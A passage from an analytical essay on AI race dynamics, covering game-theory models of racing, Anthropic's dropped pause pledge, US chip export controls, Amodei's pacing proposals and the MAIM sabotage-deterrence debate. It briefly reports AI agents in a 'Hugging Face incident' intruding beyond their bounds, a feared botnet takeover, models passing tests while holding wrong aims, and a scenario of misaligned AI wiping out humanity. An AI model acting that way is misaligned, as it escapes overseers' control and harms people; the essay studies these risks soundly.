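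Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
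| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and in this example more teams make it more dangerous. Real races may involve many teams. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Surprisingly, information increases the risk of disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can work out exactly how safe it can be and still win. With e = 1, a team whose capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins, so they have less reason to do it.

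This "curse of too much information" doesn't always hold, even within the model. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. The safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, is also the least realistic. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI developers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is harder to believe of companies whose models METR now tests regularly.

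#### When information helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption for a race between two states, because research involves luck. In their model, a state whose performance is d ahead of its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md))

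where e is the usual mathematical constant and not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of d = 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m = 1 and over 99% of the time if m = 10.

Learning about each other's capabilities can lead two states to compete less if they find they are far apart, or to drop their precautions to get ahead if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They recall that the United States pressed on with the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

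This supports Sarah Kreps's case for openness only up to a point. An intelligence explosion could make a race very decisive, and openness would then be most dangerous near the end of the race, when governments would most want to know where their rivals stood.

#### The state that is slightly behind

In the models so far, a state makes one choice about safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose repeatedly as they learn. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology, which it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

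The danger of a race depends on the state that is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing will use it even while behind. Its best technology is risky because the state doesn't yet understand it well, and catching up would let it compete with less risk. The shared danger can therefore fall when a hostile rival draws level. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that close races are the most dangerous under full information. In both models, greater hostility never makes a race safer.

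Keeping a rival slightly behind, for example by restricting its supply of chips, could be risky. A rival with no hope of catching up might give up, but one that is close behind could be both frightened and able to do something reckless.

In the model, safety research can also increase the danger, because making a powerful technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or used a weaker version. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises. Further safety improvements then reduce that chance. The effect arises only where the original danger was high enough to hold states back, so it does not show that safety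 research is harmful in general.

### How people behave in simulated races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether real people act as these models predict. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. People who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and people who were ahead chose it less often. Participants also became more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so, and their first choices predicted their later ones. Their general attitude to risk mattered less than how the race was going.

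This fits the idea of the desperate laggard quite well. It also suggests that the first moves in a race could affect how competitors behave later. But the evidence comes from exploratory analyses, which are better at suggesting explanations than confirming them, and people in an experiment don't have to answer to generals or voters.

Strategic games get a little closer to how governments decide. In Intelligence Rising, a simulation first developed in 2018, participants explore plausible futures for AI. The game is also meant to make them aware of catastrophic risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. The questions included what decision-makers should know about the next ten years of AI and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views.

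Games like this are useful for finding developments that a simple model leaves out, such as a sudden crisis or an unexpected offer. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a race is, because the designers have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is and how well precautions work, which are the things people disagree about. The results also depend on the judgments of only three facilitators, and a game designed to teach people about catastrophic risk may make players more alert to it than real officials would be.

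### Anthropic's pledge to pause

One real case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework that the company first published in September 2023. It set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

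On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced a fixed trigger for stopping with more flexible responses. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an improvement based on more than two years' experience, with new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, including regular risk reports and provisions for outside review.

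Anthropic was open that competition was one reason it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

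This is close to the reasoning of a player in the trust dilemma who no longer expects restraint from the others. But Anthropic also argues that the danger depends on who is racing, which the worked game leaves out. If careful developers drop out, the average racer becomes more reckless, so a lone pause could raise q. Whether this is true depends on how careful Anthropic is and whether others follow its example, and the company has an obvious interest in judging itself favorably on both.

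There is some dispute about how much Anthropic gave up. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a promise to delay if needed would be oddly worded if it was meant to include the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying". The same commenter accepted that an earlier piece on such pledges had also discussed escape clauses and expected the pledges to work mainly by leading to regulation, which would mean the plan was never really for one company to pause alone.

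Anthropic could rewrite its pledge whenever it liked, and the changelog in a later version lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. This weakness matters for states too, because a rival deciding whether to hold back would learn little from a promise that the other side can change by publishing a new document.

### Firms, prestige and domestic politics

Anthropic's case also points to a weakness in the models. They treat a state as one player with one set of aims, mostly safety and power. Much of the actual contest is between companies that want customers and investment, and they would compete hard even if the United States and China trusted each other completely. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology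 with uses across the economy. (They do accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.)

Prestige may also matter. Hatz describes Barnhart's work on the space race, which highlights how much the desire for status drove the United States and the Soviet Union, and suggests that the same could be true of the United States and China. Proof that a rival is harmless won't reassure a government that wants to be first for prestige.

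Some people within a state also gain from the race. Jervis observed that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex gives a state reasons to value arms in themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies use competition with China as an argument against regulation. They cite OpenAI, which said that rules on copyrighted material would harm America's prospects. Companies can benefit from the belief that there is a race whether or not China is racing.

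Profit and prestige can be included in the worked game by changing the payoffs. If they raised the value of winning alone from 5 to 8, racing would be the better reply to restraint until q exceeded 22%, instead of 7%. Many people who take loss of control seriously would put the risk below 22%, so the trust dilemma would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma and trust alone would not be enough to produce restraint.

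The people who choose to race may not be the ones who suffer the consequences, which the game can't easily capture. A chief executive who releases a model early gets much of the reward, while the risk falls on everyone. The head of state might prefer restraint and still preside over a race because nobody has told the companies to stop. But a government, unlike a company, can impose the same limit on all its domestic developers at once, so that none loses ground to the others by obeying. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. A national rule could therefore end much of the race inside a country, though companies would still point to foreign competitors, and the government would then face the trust dilemma itself.

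## Can a state win the race and still keep control?

The usual plan for winning the race without losing control is to get well ahead and then use part of the lead to work on safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it if necessary, such as by doing extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. Washington would then be strong enough to oversee an international safety regime. He expected the government to run the final stage because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI. At the time, Katzke and Futerman saw little sign of this in US policy, which still aimed at a general technological advantage over China.

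According to AI Law Wiki, Aschenbrenner called the reliable control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and warned that failure during a fast intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. This made the size of the lead very important to him. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but a lead of one or two months would not.

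Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a version for a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). This "entente" would secure its chip supply, build up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even its adversaries would eventually take this offer rather than keep resisting. The result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

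### How much lead does safety need?

Suppose a rival would need l months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader needs m months of extra safety work before it can go further. If the leader pauses for that work and the rival doesn't, the lead shrinks to l − m months. The leader can pause without falling behind only if l is at least m, and it needs a longer lead if it wants some left for negotiation or defence.

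The leader could also slow down without stopping. If it works at a fraction s of its normal speed for T months, it loses (1 − s)T months of lead, so a year at half speed shortens the lead by six months. The table shows the remaining lead in months. A negative number means the rival has moved ahead.

| Lead at the start | After a 3-month stop | After a year at half speed | After a 12-month stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
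| 4 | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| 14 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 21 | 18 | 12 |

The table assumes that the rival keeps up its normal pace, learns nothing from the leader and takes no extra time for safety. A rival worried about its own AI might stop too, but the leader can't count on that.

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead would cover a little over half of one extra year.

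Epoch's figure is only a rough guide to l because it compares released models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the real lead could be longer. The lead could also disappear in a day if a spy copied the leader's best model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level means keeping out the best-resourced states. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would not get them to four or five.

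Nobody knows m either. Suppose a government thinks it could be anything from 0 to 24 months, with every value equally likely. A seven-month lead would have a 29% chance of being long enough, and a fourteen-month lead a 58% chance. The government might not know when the work was finished, since a model that behaves well in tests may still have the wrong aims.

### Using chips to lengthen the lead

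Export controls are the United States' main tool for making l longer. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and train smaller models, so it should take longer to reach a given level. Until recently, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to supply any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips were going.

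These controls applied to physical chips, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 or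 H200 chips provide 12 million units, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a supplier can't avoid it by splitting a cluster across several buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected sites, but it would find it hard to use them for a single training run. The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs permission to start renting them out above the limit, and operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre won't say, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

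BIS also now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will divert the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

BIS will decide data-centre applications case by case rather than impose a ban, so the effect depends on how strictly officials apply the rule, and their record is uneven. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The November rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's broader rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. Nvidia had called the Biden rule "unprecedented and misguided", as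 Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports, and had argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

#### Have the controls worked?

China is still well behind in chipmaking and computing power, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have steadily narrowed the gap in models, often at a fraction of the cost. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's computing power without buying the chips itself.

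The controls therefore seem to have protected America's lead in computing better than its lead in models. The gap in models might have closed faster without them, so this doesn't prove that they failed. The controls may also matter more once AI does much of the research.

The United States has not always tried to make its lead as long as possible. It has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the country isn't consistently racing. China has mostly avoided buying the chips because it wants to build up its own industry, so the licences have probably done little to shorten the American lead. China's reluctance should still worry supporters of export controls, because the controls will have less effect in future if China is willing to accept slower progress now in return for its own chip supply.

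They also carry risks, because China can restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on Chinese components. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, says Washington has to "tread carefully" for this reason.

### Would a rival let the leader finish?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this belief, the main reason for racing, is also a reason not to race. To win, a state would have to get past three barriers: war, loss of control, and the concentration of power in its own country.

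A nuclear-armed rival that feared for its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It could use hacking or conventional weapons, and might gamble that the United States would not respond with a full nuclear strike.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but a rival could observe its construction, electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or the rival might hold back from war because it expected to win the race, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

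Their argument about close races is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. A lead long enough to allow a safe pause might also convince the rival that it was about to lose. Better security doesn't solve this. If spies can get into the American project, the rival keeps up, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

This reasoning works well against anyone who believes both that superintelligence would be decisive and that foreign leaders understand this, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Rendall and colleagues note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion was under way. But Aschenbrenner wants the leading state to slow down at that same point,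 and a rival might well use the time to strike.

Even a leading state that got through this period would have to use its lead to establish a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues point out that to do this, the United States would have to either intimidate Beijing into accepting American terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

### Would the leader stop in time?

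Racing also makes control harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. In a sudden jump, methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find better ones. Failure would also be worse, because the escaped AI could defeat the armies of great powers.

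Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why a racing state would get less out of its safety research. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the AI's capability stays below the level its developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and tests show how close the AI is to it. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests. When they show that a model is about to exceed that level, the developer has to be able to stop. If the developer will continue anyway, it gains little from knowing that the model is dangerous.

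Speed reduces the time for research too. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. They will probably have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Laws and international agreements also take time to negotiate, however quickly AI improves.

Supporters of racing can reply that safety research needs advanced models, which may soon do much of the research themselves. That argument supports reaching a useful level of capability and pausing there for a while, not continuing at full speed. Aschenbrenner would probably agree, since his plan has the leader do extra safety work at the crucial stage. The disagreement is mostly about whether a government that had spent years trying to win would pause.

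There are reasons to doubt that a state can win the race and still keep control. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. They also worry that apparent success with AGI could make governments and companies complacent about what comes next.

The physicist Max Tegmark went further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to Amodei's entente proposal. He argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would be the first to lose control. He proposed that the United States and China each set binding safety standards for their own companies, out of self-interest, and get most of AI's benefits from tools that people can control. His objection is decisive if solving alignment will take much longer than any lead a country could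 realistically hold. If alignment takes only a few months, as optimists expect, the entente could still work.

The third barrier in *The Manhattan Trap* is that the few people who control the AI might overpower everyone else in their own country, even if the AI does exactly what they want.

### What if only one side pauses?

The standard defence of racing is that a state that pauses alone gives the lead to an authoritarian rival. Katzke and Futerman show how a government could reason this way without being reckless. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it puts the chance that China builds superintelligence instead at 20%, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders think those outcomes are equally bad, they will build superintelligence.

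But the choice in this example is between building now and not building at all, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to use a lead to build later and more safely. Suppose that a year's wait would cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 4%, and let p be the chance that China gets there first during that year. The total chance of disaster from waiting is

p + (1 − p) × 0.04

This is less than 10% if p is below about 6%. A government might reasonably believe p is that low if it had a long lead, but not if its rival were a few months behind.

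The result also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. If American leaders thought it half as bad as losing control of AI, waiting would be the better choice as long as p was below about 13%. People have disagreed about this kind of comparison before. During the Cold War, some said "better dead than Red". But when scientists discussed whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the bomb, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

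The defence also assumes that the rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear evidence, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, p is lower than many people in Washington think, though it could rise if American racing persuaded China to race too.

In any case, this argument only counts against one side pausing alone. Most critics of racing want limits that bind both sides.

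### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei's views have changed since 2024. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. By September he was arguing that the whole industry had to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

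Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but says today's models are worth studying. Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need advanced models, but Amodei now uses this argument as a reason to slow down.

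His plan has three steps.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

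Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes the co-founder as saying that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

This is a real change in pace, but he has kept much of the entente. He still wants democracies to have a lead "as large as possible" and supports tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation. American companies that slowed down together would still lose ground to China, and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he acknowledges their lead limits how far they can slow down. The second step therefore faces the same limit as Aschenbrenner's plan, and only the third could remove it.

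In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally.

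Some critics object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to lead a "race to the top" on safety, which encourages others to race too. Amodei admits the tension. He thinks a company in front has more influence over others' safety practices, but also speeds up the whole field.

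#### Do leaders slow down in practice?

Some AI laboratories paused part of their work between July and September 2026, so a company near the front of the race can stop for a time. But these pauses only weakly support the strategy of winning first. The strategy requires the leader to stay stopped until the safety work is done, however close its rival gets, while a company can end its pause whenever its managers choose. A government that feared for its survival would also face far more pressure to resume than a company worried about sales.

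Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't. In September, the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit evaluators, which reduces its lead little or not at all. Amodei left the slowdown itself to agreements with other companies and governments. In February the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and in September it was still unwilling to slow down much by itself.

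In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American company finds signs that its best AI is misaligned while a Chinese project is close behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, uses its lead to build AI that it can understand better, and stays in control. The scenario is useful for thinking about how a leader might use its lead, but it isn't evidence that a real lead would be long enough, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose how far behind the Chinese project would be and how quickly the safety work would succeed.

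## Can threats of sabotage hold rivals back?

A state that fears losing the AI race could speed up its own work or threaten to sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its strategy on the second option. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. The strategy has three parts.

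- Deterrence between great powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.
- Nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track where the chips are, and developers would guard model weights and build in safeguards against misuse.
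- Competitiveness, which includes making chips and drones at home, so that a blockade of Taiwan could not cut off the supply, and setting legal limits on AI agents.

Deterrence is meant for governments, which weigh costs and benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues think terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so they propose limiting what terrorists can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other plans. They argue that leaving AI unregulated would help terrorists and rivals, and that a voluntary pause would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. In their view, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible from space, and China would respond before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about provoking a rival, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a source of stability.

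### How the threat is meant to work

MAIM starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival succeeds and keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave everyone else at its mercy. If it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including the rival's allies. A government can therefore want to stop the project without knowing which will happen.

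Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a state that started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, but that states would still be tempted because it could also produce a lasting monopoly.

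A state that wanted to stop such a project could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, or steal the model.
3. Attack its data centres or power supply openly by hacking.
4. Strike those targets physically.
5. Widen the conflict, for example by threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project well enough to escape the threat. Large data centres are hard to hide, and building them underground would take three to five times as long as normal and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. For these reasons, they describe MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in.

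They accept that this situation needs careful management, and say governments should explain the ladder to each other so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should also build large data centres far from cities and get better at disabling projects by hacking, which would reduce the need for missiles. They should agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might do the inspecting, since they could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing anything else.

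Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights against well-financed terrorists, but they don't recommend security strong enough to stop the most capable states, because a project that no foreign spy could enter would be hard to monitor or sabotage. This weaker security means a rival could steal the model, although the theft would also narrow the gap that made the rival afraid.

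The standoff is supposed to be temporary, and to end with slow development of superintelligence under joint supervision.

### The commitment problem

War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both a threatened state and its rival would prefer to fighting. Hendrycks and colleagues cite *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. One of Fearon's explanations for why states sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem: a state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to keep a bargain it made while it was weaker.

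Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting a war, and the winner would take everything. If China has an even chance of winning today, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, and so can the United States. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives China between 40 and 60.

Now suppose that American superintelligence would cut China's chance of winning a war to 5%. The United States could then expect 95 − 10 = 85 from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave China more than 15, even if it had earlier promised to share equally. If Beijing foresees this, it does better to fight now for an expected 40.

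Oscar Delaney, in his review of the MAIM debate for IAPS, suggests that the United States could try to make its promise believable by building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits. He also points out that crushing China might do the United States more harm than good, even after a decisive victory in AI. But few governments would stake their survival on a rival reaching that conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that American assurances would not comfort Russia.

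### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because enough of the other's weapons would survive to destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and argue that MAIM lacks, or might lack, each of them. The main differences are as follows.

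| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Loss of the AI project, and possibly more |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the project is complete |
| Trigger | A nuclear launch | A judgement that the research has become too dangerous |
| Visibility | The defender can see missiles coming | Rivals have to infer progress from incomplete evidence |
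| Certainty | Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may fail or only cause a delay |

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics take the comparison with MAD too literally. MAD threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM works by disabling a project before it is finished, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. They say it doesn't require knowing who carried out an attack either, because a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur might be. They also say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

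They are right about surviving a first strike, but attribution matters more than they acknowledge. They want mild sabotage to warn a rival that it is close to the limit. A rival that thinks the damage was an ordinary fault gets no warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country. OpenAI was slow to trace even the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and officials trying to explain a failed training run during a crisis might have less time.

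MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace as long as nobody acts, but under MAIM, a state that sees a rival's AI project becoming more dangerous must either attack first or accept the risk. It has to choose before it knows what the project would do.

### When does an attack pay?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. A simple condition shows when such an attack on an AI project would be worthwhile:

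s·π·L > C + e·W

Here s is the chance that the attack works, and π (pi) is the chance that the project would otherwise do harm of size L, either by giving the rival dominance or by escaping control. C is the attacker's direct loss from carrying out the attack, and e is the chance that the attack starts a war, in which the attacker would lose W. The left side is the harm the attacker expects to prevent, and the right side is the loss it expects from attacking.

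Suppose π = 0.3, L = 100, C = 2, e = 0.05 and W = 200. The expected cost of attacking is 2 + 0.05 × 200 = 12. If the attack has an even chance of working (s = 0.5), it prevents an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, so it is worthwhile. If s = 0.3, it prevents only 9, so it is not worthwhile. The break-even point is s = 0.4.

The next table starts from s = 0.5 and changes one number at a time.

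| Change | Harm prevented | Cost | Does attacking pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| Attack less likely to work (s = 0.3) | 9 | 12 | No |
| Project less likely to do harm (π = 0.2) | 10 | 12 | No |
| Smaller harm (L = 50) | 7.5 | 12 | No |
| War more likely (e = 0.1) | 15 | 22 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest disagreement about any one quantity can reverse the decision. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns these quantities.

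The condition compares attacking now with never attacking, but a real government could also wait. Waiting would let the government learn more about the danger, but it would also give the rival time to protect or finish its project.

The size of L depends on whether superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it would, citing model theft, gradual progress and nuclear weapons that would survive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can't base its security on the hope that a recursion won't turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Their reply shows why a government that believes a rival could gain dominance might attack, even if that belief is wrong, but it doesn't show that China's leaders believe this.

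### Can rivals see the danger in time?

To estimate π, a government has to know roughly what its rival is building and how dangerous it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Wildeford and Delaney add that even if a project is conducted openly, foreign observers may be unable to tell what its AI could do in a war.

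In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis explains that a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody designed it for that. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable by improving the tools around it. A foreign intelligence service faces the same problems and has to work from a distance.

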